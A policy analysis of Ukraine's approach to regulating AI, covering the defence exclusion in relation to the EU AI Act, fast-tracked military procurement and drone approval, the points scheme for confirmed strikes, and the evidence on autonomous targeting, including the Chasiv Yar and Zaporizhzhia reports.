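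Article 3 of the Council of Europe convention excludes national defence entirely. It also lets a state choose not to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, but those activities must still comply with international human rights law and respect democratic institutions. Komersant's *Security and transparency* pointed out the defence exclusion when Ukraine signed the convention.

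Kozhukhar and Petrenko consider the Ukrainian exclusion to be in line with the EU's. That is right for weapons, but the two can differ for other uses of AI because the EU's exclusion depends on a system's purpose, while the ministry's wording refers to the defence sector. If a drone factory uses AI to rank job applicants, the purpose is hiring, which the EU treats as high-risk. Read literally, the ministry's wording could exempt the system because the factory belongs to the defence sector. The ministry's wording is narrower in one respect, since it does not mention national security and so gives the intelligence services no clear exemption. The White Paper has no legal force, so these differences will matter only if the bill adopts its wording.

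### A drone model at the border

The wording has practical effects for dual-use technology, meaning technology with both civilian and military applications. For example, a Ukrainian company might train a computer vision model on combat footage to find people and vehicles in drone video. The army could put it on reconnaissance drones. Later, the border service could use it to look for people crossing the western border illegally, and the company could then sell it to the border police in Romania, an EU member.

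| Step | Under the EU AI Act | Under Ukrainian rules in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training for army drones | Excluded | No AI-specific civilian rules |
| Use in combat | Excluded | Law of armed conflict, no civilian AI rules |
| Use by Ukraine's border service to find people | Would be high-risk if Ukraine were a member | Data protection law where it applies, plus voluntary tools |
| Sale to Romania's border police | High-risk, with duties from 2 December 2027 | No additional AI duties |

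Even if the software stays the same between the second step and the third, the change of purpose is enough to bring it under the EU Act. According to the preamble, a military system comes under the Act when an organisation uses it for civilian or law enforcement purposes, even temporarily, and that organisation must make it comply. Detecting people for border control is on the Act's high-risk list. That entry concerns "natural persons", so it would not cover a model that detected only vehicles.

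Compliance would take considerable work. The model was trained on soldiers in trenches, so it might miss a child in a winter coat or do badly in a forest. The developer would have to show that the training data suited the new setting, and describe data that the army may want to keep secret. The border service would have to assess the effect on people's rights before first using the model, and appoint someone able to overrule the model. If the service added facial recognition, a second entry on the high-risk list would also apply. But the developer could check the detection model's compliance without an outside auditor, so even the EU's rules would depend heavily on the company's honesty until a regulator investigated.

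No AI law yet governs the third step in Ukraine. The border service could choose whether to do a HUDERIA assessment. After ratification, the convention would add duties for public authorities, although the government could argue that border surveillance protects national security. Military and civilian uses are also harder to separate in wartime. Ukraine's border service has combat units at the front as well as patrols in the west, and the same drone team might do both jobs in one month. Under the EU's wording, the patrol work would bring the system within the Act because its purpose would no longer be exclusively military.

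### Kostenko's case for a separate law

Some Ukrainian critics think the project starts from the wrong model. Oleksii Kostenko (2026), in *Щит має бути дешевшим за меч*, argues that Europeans wrote their law for a world in which AI picks music, assesses loan applications and sorts CVs. Ukrainian AI guides a drone towards a column of trucks a hundred kilometres beyond the front and finds the target by itself over the last few hundred metres. Kostenko, who heads a laboratory for technology and law at an institute of Ukraine's National Academy of Legal Sciences, objects that Ukraine is about to describe something it knows first-hand in other people's words.

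Kostenko would build the law on "defensive acceleration", an idea from Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Buterin proposes steering technical progress towards tools that make defence cheaper and more effective than attack. According to ZN.UA's summary of the essay, Kostenko gives the example of an AI-guided interceptor drone that costs a few thousand dollars and destroys a missile worth a million. If defenders can do that reliably, attacking becomes much less worthwhile.

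He is right that copying the EU Act would leave Ukraine's most consequential AI, its military systems, without a dedicated law. But the Act would not restrict those systems either, because it excludes military AI and leaves it to national governments. Ukraine could therefore pass separate military rules and still match the EU on civilian systems. The ministry's warning against mixing EU provisions with foreign ones concerns civilian AI, where a domestic alternative could force Ukraine to rewrite its law before accession.

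Defensive acceleration would also be hard to use as a legal test. The vision model in an interceptor could, with some retraining, steer an attack drone. Destroying the trucks in Kostenko's example is tactically an attack, yet it is part of defending the country. An official who inspected the software could not tell whether it was for attack or defence. The idea works better as a guide to spending. A grant committee could ask how much a project would cost per missile or drone destroyed and compare that with what the enemy pays for each one. The difference will often be smaller than in Kostenko's example, because some interceptors miss and many of their targets are attack drones that cost tens of thousands of dollars, not a million.

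His argument does expose a weakness in the case for close alignment. The EU designed its Act for countries at peace, and its drafters had little reason to think about developers who move between the army and civilian customers every few months. Ukraine meets this problem more often than any member state and could propose rules for it through the European AI Board, which it joined in 2025. Supporters of alignment can reply that a candidate country will have more influence over the EU's rules if it first shows that it can apply them. That seems right for the civilian rules, since Ukraine still has to prove that it can run a regulator.

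### The case against a broad exclusion

Civil society groups make the opposite criticism, that the exclusion exempts too much. While the EU was negotiating the Act, the campaign network European Digital Rights and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law opposed a blanket national security exemption. They feared that governments would invoke national security to keep surveillance tools outside the Act's safeguards, and they wanted any exemption to be decided case by case. The concern is more serious in Ukraine, where martial law has given many agencies a role in defence and officials have a strong incentive to describe projects as military.

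In *AI in conflict* (2026), the Council of Europe's human rights commissioner, Michael O'Flaherty, went further and called for rules on military AI itself. He accepts that AI-supported systems can help to protect civilians and reduce military casualties if people use them responsibly. But he warns that the systems are often opaque and unpredictable and that mistakes have already had devastating results (Ancsy, 2026, in *Európa Tanács*, citing a news agency). He also warns that technology built for war can pass into civilian life, where people could use it to manipulate information or disrupt infrastructure.

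The ministry's main answer is that one-sided limits would help Russia. This is persuasive for rules that make a weapon slower or less accurate, or that force the army to publish how it works. It is much less persuasive for rules that require record-keeping or testing before use, because records and tests can also help the army by revealing faults. The answer does not apply to the third step of the border example, because that step concerns people crossing into Romania, not Russian soldiers, and Ukraine loses nothing at the front if the border service has to check its model first.

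Defenders of a broad exclusion could still object that a check at the border takes staff away from more urgent work, or that documents about training data could leak. Those are reasons to keep the check short and the documents secret. The EU similarly records high-risk systems for policing and border control in a non-public part of its database.

The bill's drafters could settle much of this by adopting the EU's word "exclusively" and requiring agencies to notify the regulator whenever they put a military system to civilian use. Officials could add this check to the planned licence for selling defence developments on civilian markets, but the licence would not cover systems that one state body transfers to another without a sale.

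## How military AI is tested and bought in weeks

Ukraine's planned AI law will leave out weapons, so the main checks on military AI are those any new weapon must pass before the army buys it. The government has shortened or dropped many of these checks since 2022. Suppose a company of a dozen engineers has built a small attack drone with an onboard computer vision model. The company needs money, a trial, official approval and a buyer, and it will have to update the model when Russian troops change their camouflage.

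Before 2022 such a company had little chance of selling to the army. The General Staff decided what it needed, and the Ministry of Defence added the request to the state's defence purchasing plan, which had covered three years at a time since 2017. A state-owned enterprise or design bureau often developed the weapon. *How Ukraine Rebuilt Its Military Acquisition System Around Commercial Technology*, a report by the think tank CSIS that draws on interviews with officials, soldiers and manufacturers, estimates how long each stage took before the invasion and how long it takes now.

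| Stage | Before 2022 | Since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the requirement | 3–6 months | Weeks to a few months |
| Concept and prototype | 3–20 years | A few weeks to 6 months |
| Testing and approval | 1–2 years | Often 2 weeks for drones, up to 3 months for other equipment |
| Contract | 6–12 months | 1–6 months |
| Production and delivery | 2–5 years | 3–12 months |

The shortest estimates since 2022 add up to about half a year and the longest to about two and a half years, so "weeks" describes the approval of a drone better than the whole process. The old minimum was still much longer, at nearly seven years. This comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because the old estimates for prototypes reflect state design bureaus, some of which built missiles, while the new ones come from private companies.

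The old checks also gave less protection than their length suggests. In 2021 Oleksiy Reznikov, then defence minister, said that the procurement system had met only 13% of the General Staff's requests for new or upgraded equipment since 2014. About 95% of state defence purchases were secret, with little real competition, and officials told CSIS that the secrecy left room for corruption.

### Registration and a grant

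The company would probably start with Brave1. Six state bodies, including the defence ministry and the General Staff, founded it in April 2023, according to *Defense tech to become one of the rapid economic growth drivers* (2023) from Ukraine's Ministry of Economy. InVenture reported that Brave1 had brought together more than 2,500 companies by mid-2026. Registration helps a company meet soldiers and learn what they need, but the army still has to approve the product. In 2024, only 60 of the more than 1,600 developments on the platform had that approval, according to UNN's *The Brave1 defense cluster has already provided 186 grants worth $3.2 million* (2024).

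In peacetime the General Staff normally had to ask for a weapon before the state paid anyone to develop it. Brave1 instead works from a list of 53 priorities it drew up with the armed forces, as Ukraine's Ministry of Defence explained in *Brave1 launches new grants for defense technology projects*. Applicants for EU-funded grants go through a compliance review, a defence assessment and a pitch. The defence ministry and the General Staff sit on the selection committee, according to *EU4UA Defence Tech*, an announcement by the EU's diplomatic service.

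Brave1's main programme pays between 500,000 and 8 million hryvnias (roughly $11,000 to $180,000), depending on how close the product is to ready. In September 2026, Компьютерное Обозрение's *Brave1 вже профінансував українські defense-розробки на 6,2 млрд грн* reported that Brave1 had awarded more than 1,000 grants worth 6.2 billion hryvnias since 2023. The main programme accounted for 977 of them but only 2.3 billion hryvnias. A further 3.7 billion went to 34 projects in competitions for products with set specifications, in fields such as ballistic missiles, air defence and autonomy. Brave1 therefore spends most of its grant money on a few large projects, although most recipients are small ones like the drone company.

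### Approval on the manufacturer's evidence

The company then needs codification, in which the defence ministry gives its drone a NATO stock number and approves it for military use. Before 2022, this came after factory tests, state trials and a review by a high-level military commission. Now a new weapon needs only approval for operation. According to CSIS, that approval is valid only in wartime, and officials expect every system to go through the full procedure once the fighting stops.

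| Peacetime check | Wartime change | Legal basis | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full procedure for adoption into service | Postponed until after the war | Resolution 345 | Approval for wartime use |
| Review of the documents | 20 days from November 2023, 10 days from May 2024 | Resolution 345, then a ministry instruction | Single review of five documents |
| State inspection of delivered drones | Optional from February 2025 | Resolution 176, amending Resolution 1275 | Manufacturer's certificate and tests |
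| State confirmation that it needs the product | Dropped in March 2026 | Cabinet amendments of 2 March 2026 | Manufacturer applies when ready |
| State approval of the technical specification | Dropped in March 2026 | Cabinet amendments of 2 March 2026 | Manufacturer approves and registers its own |

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence lists the paperwork in *Only five documents*: a product description, a test programme, a test report, a draft specification and the design documents. The company may run the tests itself or ask to use a military range. Resolution 1450 of December 2024 updated the procedure for tactical drones and jammers, according to the ministry's *For the attention of manufacturers of weapons and military equipment*. A directorate of the General Staff tests these products and issues the approval, so the state has kept some independent testing.

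Ukraine has given up more control over what arrives after a purchase. UNN reported that under Resolution 176 the buyer could accept drones without its own representatives present, on the basis of a certificate for each item. The 2026 amendments then exempted tactical drones and jammers from the standard state quality assurance, according to the law firm Sayenko Kharenko's summary, *Ukraine simplifies the codification of military products*. The manufacturer now takes full responsibility for quality. It has reason to be careful because a bad batch could lose it customers, but soldiers will often be the ones who discover the faults.

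None of the five documents is specific to AI. The test report must confirm each characteristic the manufacturer declares. If the manufacturer declares range, speed and payload, its tests can confirm all three without measuring how often the vision model mistakes a tractor for a tank. The General Staff's testers may check this, but the ministry's published guidance does not require it. The guidance also does not cover software updates, so it is unclear how much a manufacturer can retrain its model before the product needs a new approval.

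Ukraine's Ministry of Defence codified 1,526 models of weapons and equipment in the first eight months of 2026, or about six a day, compared with 983 in the same months of 2025, according to its *Deep strike, middle strike, electronic warfare* (2026). Of the 2026 models, 565 were Ukrainian-made drone systems. Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, defended the 2026 amendments by saying that the country had seven drone manufacturers at the start of the invasion and now had more than 500, according to the ministry's *Ministry of Defence streamlines weapons codification*.

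These figures measure output rather than quality, and more approvals do not necessarily put more weapons at the front. Columbia SIPA (2026) found that 60% of manufacturing capacity stood idle in 2025 for lack of contracts. Faster approval would therefore only lengthen many companies' wait for an order.

### Purchase and feedback

Traditionally, a unit's annual request goes up to the General Staff and the ministry, and the Defence Procurement Agency runs a tender. The agency gets better prices on large orders, but a drone may be out of date by the time it arrives. Ukraine's Cabinet therefore gave nearly 700 units their own purchasing budgets, according to CSIS's *How and Why Ukraine’s Military Is Going Digital*. Babel reported that their commanders can buy drones and tactical jammers without the General Staff's agreement. The state kept some price controls, including an expert valuation of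 each product and a profit cap of 25% of production costs.

In July 2025 the procurement agency began to combine the two routes in DOT-Chain Defence, an online catalogue that it first tried with 12 brigades. The agency's contract with the manufacturer sets a maximum quantity. Brigades then order what they need, and the agency pays after delivery. Urgent orders can arrive within a few weeks.

Manufacturers need to hear about faults once their drones are in use, but complaints have often passed through commanders or volunteers and reached the engineers late or not at all. In 2025 the defence ministry was planning a feedback function in Army+, its app for soldiers. A soldier would enter the drone's serial number, choose a problem from a short list and describe what happened, and the report would go straight to the manufacturer. Its engineers could then change the radio frequencies or retrain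 the model, and send out an update.

In the March draft of the AI strategy, Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation aims to cut the time between confirming a military need and deploying an AI system in the field to less than 12 weeks by 2028 and less than eight by 2030. In CSIS's shortest estimates, the contract and delivery alone take four months, so most of the improvement would have to come from faster buying and production. Software can be quicker because it doesn't have to be manufactured.

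The target is also easy to game. Since March 2026, companies have been able to get their products codified before the state confirms any need for them. Officials could wait until a finished product is available, confirm the need, deploy the product a few weeks later and still meet the target, even if soldiers had waited a year for it.

### Points for confirmed strikes

Units can also get equipment with points. A drone crew uploads video of a strike to DELTA, the army's battle management system, and its unit receives points once the hit is confirmed, according to SOFX's *Ukraine Turns Drone Strikes Into a Game with New Digital Points System* (2025). The unit spends them on Brave1 Market, an online shop for drones, jammers and ground robots. The Kyiv Independent (2026) reported that about 95% of drone units had joined by April 2026. In less than four months that year, units ordered equipment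 worth 14 billion hryvnias and received more than 181,000 items, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Defence's *Over 181,000 drones, UGVs, EW systems, and other equipment were supplied* (2026). Those orders were worth more than twice as much as all the grants Brave1 had awarded since 2023.

Andrii Hrytseniuk, the head of Brave1, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), "The more you destroy, the more you receive." The scheme sends equipment to crews that have shown they can use it, and it gives commanders video evidence instead of unverified reports. It also lets the ministry influence what crews attack. In early 2026 the ministry planned to vary the points by the target's distance to encourage strikes on Russian supply lines, according to hi-tech.ua's *Aviation, air defense, and snipers will get E-points for enemy damage*.

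It is harder to tell whether the points make units more effective. The Independent reported that units in the scheme killed or wounded 18,000 Russian soldiers in September 2025, twice as many as in October 2024. But Ukraine's drone forces were growing anyway, so the increase may have little to do with the points.

The scheme also favours units that are already successful, because they get more drones, which help them earn more points. A unit with poor equipment or few visible targets falls behind, even if it needs the drones more. Crews get no strike points for preventing an attack, or for holding fire because they cannot tell whether a man in a field is a soldier, so they have an incentive to shoot when they are unsure.

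Officials have addressed part of this problem by adding points for reconnaissance, ground-robot missions, snipers and air defence. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence also promised more points for innovative uses of technology. These changes reward a wider range of work, but restraint is still hard to reward because it leaves no result to verify.

The videos alone cannot show how often an AI guidance system works. Drones struck nearly 820,000 targets in 2025, and the military recorded each strike, according to the President of Ukraine. Analysts also need records of the flights that missed, but crews earn nothing by submitting those. Orders from the shop may be a better guide to quality, since units have limited points and will not want to waste them on a bad drone. However, orders are also imperfect evidence, because CSIS found that many units stayed with familiar suppliers and did not know about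 better products.

### Test in Ukraine

Foreign companies can enter the system through Test in Ukraine, which Fedorov announced on 17 July 2025 at a conference in Germany, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine invites foreign defense companies to test weapons on the battlefield*. Forty-five foreign companies had applied by 11 August, Kohanets (2025) reported in *Ukraine’s Brave1 Program Attracts 45 Foreign Firms*. The applicants included companies from Australia, North America, Taiwan and Britain, a Brave1 spokesperson told DSEI Gateway. The German arms company Diehl was the first to take part. It is unclear how many applications led to a trial.

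A company can bring its own engineers to Ukraine and adjust the product during the trial. Or it can send samples, train the Ukrainian users online and wait for the results, according to The Gaze's *Ukraine Opens Front Line to Foreign Weapons Testing*. The company receives a performance report, comments from soldiers and technical advice on improvements, and it may find a Ukrainian partner to produce the weapon with. Ukraine gets an early look at foreign technology. Its priorities include air defence, interceptor drones, AI systems and ways to stop glide bombs, according to Harici. The programme shortens the peacetime process of getting a testing permit, which Hrytseniuk says can take months elsewhere.

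The company risks its samples and perhaps its trade secrets. According to Digital State, Brave1 offers guidance on what to do with damaged or destroyed equipment, but it is unclear who pays for the loss. If the company's engineers stay at home, the Ukrainian users bear nearly all the physical risk.

The size of that risk depends on where the trial happens. UNITED24 Media mentions both combat zones and equipped ranges with near-combat conditions. A guidance fault on a range spoils a test, but at the front it can leave soldiers without support or cause a weapon to hit the wrong people. OECD's *Ukraine Launches Platform for Foreign AI-Enabled Weapons Testing in Active War Zone* (2025), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, describes significant risks but no reported harm.

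Testers on a range can also isolate the effect of one condition, such as light or jamming, by flying the same approach fifty times and changing only that condition. They can't do this at the front, where many conditions change at once. Ukraine's state ranges offer free tests with an agreed method and an expert report, and foreign companies can apply after extra security and import checks, according to Innovation Agency Lithuania's *Testing opportunities in Ukraine*. It makes sense for developers to use a range first and then run a field trial, which can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for.

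In July 2026, NATO and Brave1 opened a competition for joint Ukrainian and allied teams working on air defence and protection against drones. To receive funding of up to €1 million, each team must test its product through the Test in Ukraine programme, according to InternetUA's *Brave1 та НАТО виділяють до 1 млн євро на спільні оборонні розробки* (2026).

### Incompatible drones and weak oversight

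Vitaliy Goncharuk, who chaired Ukraine's AI committee from 2019 to 2023, thinks other countries should not copy this model. In *Ukraine Isn't the Model for Winning the Innovation War*, Goncharuk (2025) accepts that letting units buy for themselves was crucial early in the war. But he argues that it produced a "zoo" of incompatible systems from companies that mostly assemble parts and lack the engineers to develop anything complex. Russia, by contrast, has concentrated on a few designs that large firms improve and mass-produce. He also argues that corruption spread to individual units when they began buying equipment with little oversight.

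CSIS supports part of this criticism. It counted more than 550 types of unmanned system on the government-backed marketplace, many of which could not exchange data with DELTA. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) is more favourable, and describes DELTA and similar programs as making Ukraine's mixed equipment work together. Both accounts can be right, because software can put video from many kinds of drone on one map if their makers connect them, but it cannot make their batteries or spare parts interchangeable.

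Goncharuk's complaint about money is weaker. He put Brave1's grants at only about $8 million by 2025, but Brave1 reported 2.2 billion hryvnias (more than $50 million) after its first two years.

The evidence of corruption in the units comes mostly from Goncharuk's own account, although CSIS also found weak oversight of their purchases. DOT-Chain Defence partly addresses the problem by recording who ordered what and keeping payment with the central agency. The "Danish model", in which allies pay Ukrainian manufacturers directly for weapons, is another partial solution. Bondar testified to a US commission in *From Production to Procurement* that the model reduces the risk of corruption.

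The government can also keep a review that wartime rules might let it skip. In October 2025 it approved an experimental scheme for passing the defence ministry's own inventions to manufacturers. The anti-corruption agency (NACP) had reviewed the draft, and the government accepted all its recommendations, according to the agency's *Transfer of Ministry of Defense of Ukraine developments to verified companies* (2025).

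In December 2025 Ukraine's state auditor, the Accounting Chamber, acknowledged the technical results of the country's defence innovation system but found that until 2025 the system had lacked a suitable strategy and legal basis. No legal act defined Brave1, and the targets for results were unclear. The auditors also wanted a better way to choose which projects to fund, dev.ua reported. Fedorov, whose ministry ran Brave1 at the time, presented the audit as proof that the grants worked, according to ArmyInform's *Accounting Chamber* (2025). Some products reached the front, but without clear targets it is hard to judge whether the money could have achieved more elsewhere.

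### What a military sandbox teaches the state

Brave1's trials and the wartime approvals form a kind of military sandbox, in which developers try products with real users before the full requirements apply. The digital ministry's regulatory sandbox also allows early trials of civilian products, but it is also meant to collect feedback for future rules. The military sandbox mainly tests whether weapons work against Russian forces. The results go to the manufacturer, the soldiers and the buyer, but not to a regulator, because none exists for defence AI.

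The state has still learned from the process, changing its approval and purchasing rules at least five times between November 2023 and March 2026, mostly to remove steps that delayed deliveries. After the audit, the fund that runs Brave1's grants added safeguards to ensure that applications are properly reviewed, according to a 2026 follow-up by Ukraine's Accounting Chamber. These changes cover how the state pays for and buys weapons, but there is little public evidence that failures in the field have led to new performance requirements for AI systems.

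The ministry could add such requirements without slowing approval much. If several companies' vision models failed in snow, it could ask the next applicant for a winter test. It would first have to collect reports of false detections by different manufacturers' models in one place. Army+ could collect them if the ministry added false detections to the app's list of faults. The reports could stay secret so that Russia would not learn which drones were unreliable.

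The planned working group on ethics and law could propose such requirements, but it is not due until December 2027. At its early 2026 pace, the ministry will have codified about 3,000 more models of weapons and equipment by then.

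## How much of a strike drones carry out on their own

Ukraine asks for the same documents to approve an attack drone whether a pilot flies it all the way to the target or software takes over on the way. The risks differ depending on which decisions the software makes.

Calling a drone "autonomous" does not show how much of a strike it carries out on its own. Kateryna Bondar's March 2025 study for CSIS, *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, found that Ukraine had no legal or policy definition of the term and that its armed forces also used it for uncrewed systems in general. People may still steer uncrewed systems by remote control, as they did in December 2024, when Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, with dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry. It was Ukraine's first fully uncrewed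 operation.

### The six stages

A strike has six stages. Navigation takes the drone to the right area. Search means looking there for possible targets, and recognition means working out what each object is. A person or a program then chooses a target. The approach is the last stretch of flight, and the attack is the impact or the release of a bomb.

| Stage | Piloted drone | Drone with terminal guidance | Long-range Lyutyi drone | Fully autonomous drone |
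|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Pilot | Pilot, with some help from software | Partly software, on a route people planned | Software |
| Search | Pilot | Pilot | Analysts, before launch | Software, in an area people set |
| Recognition | Pilot | Pilot, sometimes with software suggestions | Analysts, before launch | Software |
| Choice of target | Pilot | Pilot | Planners, before launch | Software |
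| Approach | Pilot | Software | Mainly the operator | Software |
| Attack | Pilot | Software | Operator | Software |

Terminal guidance, software that steers a drone over the last part of its flight, is the main use of AI on attack drones. The pilot finds a truck on the video screen, marks it and hands over control. The software then flies the drone the last 100 to 1,000 metres, Bondar told Breaking Defense in *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones*. The pilot can still make small corrections while the radio link works, but if it fails, nobody can call the drone off, even if a civilian walks up to the truck.

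Recognising a target is different from choosing to attack it. When a program draws a box around a truck and labels it, the program has recognised the truck, but a pilot can ignore the box. The program chooses the target only when it can attack without a person's approval. People still influence that choice by setting the search area and the kinds of object the program looks for, but they do so before they know who or what is there.

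Search and recognition can also happen away from the attack drone. In DELTA, AI models rank live video streams by how much is happening in them, so analysts can watch the busiest first. People still did most of the identifying and logging in early 2025, according to CSIS.

Software doesn't take over the stages of a strike in a fixed order. The Lyutyi, which Ukraine uses against Russian oil refineries, flies parts of its route by itself, but the final approach was still mainly manual when CSIS interviewed one of its operators, who receives a plan of 15 to 20 pages for each mission. With a small drone that has terminal guidance, a person is in charge until the approach, when software takes over. Ranking drones on a single scale of autonomy would therefore be misleading. The choice of target is the most important stage for judging the risk to people.

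### Jamming and the shortage of pilots

Some Russian jammers protect only a few hundred metres around valuable equipment, so a drone often loses its link during the approach. Hills, buildings and Ukraine's own jammers can also block the signal. Terminal guidance can still steer the drone to the target without the link if the pilot marks the target before the picture breaks up.

Automatic guidance toward a target the pilot has marked does not help if the link fails before the pilot can see the target. A Ukrainian drone manufacturer complained in 2024 that Russia was placing jammers along the front line instead of near targets, which made it hard to stay in contact with drones after launch, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025). A drone that loses contact on the way has to either fly to a position someone chose in advance, which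 is little use against a moving vehicle, or find and choose a target by itself. The more of the route Russia jams, the stronger the military case for letting the drone choose.

In 2024 and early 2025 both armies turned to drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, because machine vision was not yet good enough to beat jamming. Jammers do not affect the cable, so the pilot can see and steer until impact. Jamming alone therefore doesn't force an army to let software choose targets.

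But the cable does not reduce the number of pilots needed. The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* cites the usual estimate that Russia has about three times as much manpower as Ukraine. *‘We don’t have infantry’* (Livingstone, 2026) describes a front line that machines increasingly hold. The Russian drone unit Rubicon also makes killing pilots a priority.

Terminal guidance reduces the skill a pilot needs. Small attack drones are difficult to fly by hand, but CSIS found that soldiers can learn to use the automatic functions in 30 minutes to a day. Terminal guidance does much less to reduce the number of pilots needed, because a pilot still has to find and mark each target. One person can run many strikes at once only if software takes over that work. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company The Fourth Law makes guidance modules, hopes full autonomy will multiply Ukraine's drone forces "by a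 factor of 100". The shortage of pilots is probably a more lasting reason than jamming to let software choose targets, because fiber-optic cables can protect a pilot's link to the drone from jamming but don't reduce the need for pilots.

### Success rates and numbers

According to the best-known figures, from Bondar's CSIS study, manually flown drones hit their targets about 10–20% of the time, while drones with autonomous navigation, including terminal guidance, hit theirs about 70–80% of the time. At the higher rate, an army would need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine.

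These rates come from Bondar's interviews with dozens of Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Several interviewees from different military organisations and companies agreed that the figures were correct, but nobody tested the two kinds of drone against similar targets. The manufacturers had a commercial interest in a high number, and soldiers may remember successes better than failures. The higher rate may also leave out drones that crashed before the pilot could mark a target, in which case the two rates measure different things.

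How much guidance improves the success rate also depends on the pilot. The study describes guided strikes as three to four times more likely to succeed, which fits a manual success rate of about 20%. With a manual rate of 10%, they would be seven or eight times more likely to succeed. But very skilled pilots told CSIS they succeeded 30–50% of the time without guidance, so for them guided strikes would be 1.4 to 2.7 times more likely to succeed. A "success" also may not destroy the target, since interviewees expected to hit a tank somewhere, but not necessarily where the hit would destroy it.

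Few drones had this guidance at the time. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones it contracted that year. Bondar told Breaking Defense that the real number could be much higher. She also estimated that the armed forces wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones they bought in 2025. Breaking Defense expected this to increase killing power twelve-fold, which looks far too high. If half the drones became four times as likely to hit and the rest stayed the same, the same number of drones would make two and a half times as many hits.

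In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group that works mainly from published statements and combat footage, concluded that neither side was using AI drones at scale. CSIS's figure of 0.5% is also a small share, but the institute's evidence showed much worse performance than CSIS's did. In footage from January 2024, a Russian Lancet drone locked onto an armoured vehicle and then swerved into a pile of debris. In May 2025 a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested machine vision for almost two years described it as "raw" and mediocre on the small drones used at the front. It worked normally on longer-range fixed-wing drones, but the small ones struggled to get close enough to a target and to follow it when it moved.

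Both accounts could be accurate for different drones. CSIS's interviewees may have been describing the better systems, used by skilled units, while the manufacturer was describing ordinary front-line conditions. But a government that budgets for a 70–80% success rate across a million drones would probably get a lower one.

Terminal guidance has since become much more common. The Kyiv Independent, apparently writing in late 2025, called it fairly standard on small attack drones. By August 2026 both armies were using machine vision at scale, but only in the final stage of a strike, to lock onto targets an operator had chosen, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation. It is unclear what share of Ukraine's drones had AI guidance in 2026, or whether the share ever reached the half Bondar expected.

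Newer performance figures are no more reliable than the old ones. Azhnyuk cited preliminary results from one brigade whose hit rate rose from 20% to 80% with his company's product. Merlin Hipp, the founder of the German company Lancelot Systems, said the company's model identified Russian targets with more than 80% certainty, according to Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, from around early 2026. The percentages shown above each vehicle in the demonstration seem to be the model's own confidence scores, which are a poor guide to how often it is right. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told the same outlet that in battlefield tests AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that human pilots could see.

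### The Chasiv Yar report

The best-known claim that Ukraine has gone beyond terminal guidance concerns a test in about mid-2024 near Chasiv Yar, a heavily contested town west of Bakhmut. New Scientist published the claim on 10 June 2026 under a headline stating that autonomous drones had killed soldiers for the first time. The Oxford Internet Institute's notice about the article, *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), describes the source as a senior figure in the Ukrainian defence industry. According to Tom's Hardware, he is Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone maker who spoke at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy.

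In Kokhanovskyy's account, Ukrainian forces sent ten four-rotor drones towards the front in a "Terminator mode". The drones cut their communications, searched an area and attacked whatever they found. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," he said. Pilots later flew other drones over the area and concluded that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

The only evidence for the deaths is therefore Kokhanovskyy's account of a later inspection. He may well have good information, but he makes drones and wants Ukraine to relax its rules on autonomous targeting, so he benefits from publicity for a successful test. Other weapons could have killed the soldiers, since the two armies were fighting over the town. It is also unconfirmed who authorised the test and whether the software could tell soldiers from anyone else.

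Some later accounts state the claim more firmly than this evidence allows. Castellanos-Jankiewicz's *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (2026) says the drones killed "at least two combatants", although the original phrase was "a couple of soldiers". Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) says the manufacturer "confirmed" the killings, but a manufacturer's support for its own industry's claim is not independent confirmation. The article did add the caveat "if true".

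*Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports that Kyiv has not officially confirmed the test. Ukraine officially maintains that it does not field systems that can select and attack targets without a person. The journal's two articles describe the Ukrainian rule differently. One describes a ban on fully autonomous targeting at the final stage, while the other describes a ban on any use of AI during the final stage of interception, which would outlaw the terminal guidance that the army openly buys. The narrower version is more plausible, but neither article names the law or order that contains the rule.

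There is now more reason to doubt the official position. In late July 2026, shortly after his dismissal as defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov said that Ukrainian forces were testing AI systems in occupied Crimea that select targets independently. His statement suggests that Ukraine's ban, whatever its exact wording, allows tests against real targets, though it doesn't prove that the Chasiv Yar test happened two years earlier. Nobody had reported deaths from the Crimean tests by late August.

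### The Zaporizhzhia strike

The evidence is better for a Russian attack on 6 July 2026, when a drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Ukrainian investigators believe operators sent the drone to the petrol station and its software then chose what to hit. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), the developers had reportedly trained the software to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get around a building and exploded before it reached the tanks.

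The investigators relied on several clues. The drone flew in a group of about six, which sent no radio signals and had cameras but no antennas. The drones carried small commercial computers made by Nvidia. The computer in the drone that struck the city was not encrypted, so experts could see its stored images of the terrain and code listing the kinds of objects the drone would attack.

The computer alone is weak evidence that software chose the target, because some reconnaissance drones carry the same model to process video. The missing antennas suggest that nobody was steering by radio, but a drone without a radio link could also fly to fixed coordinates. The claim therefore depends mainly on the code, which Ukrainian experts examined. New York Times reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed that they were its products, but the newspaper did not show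 the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

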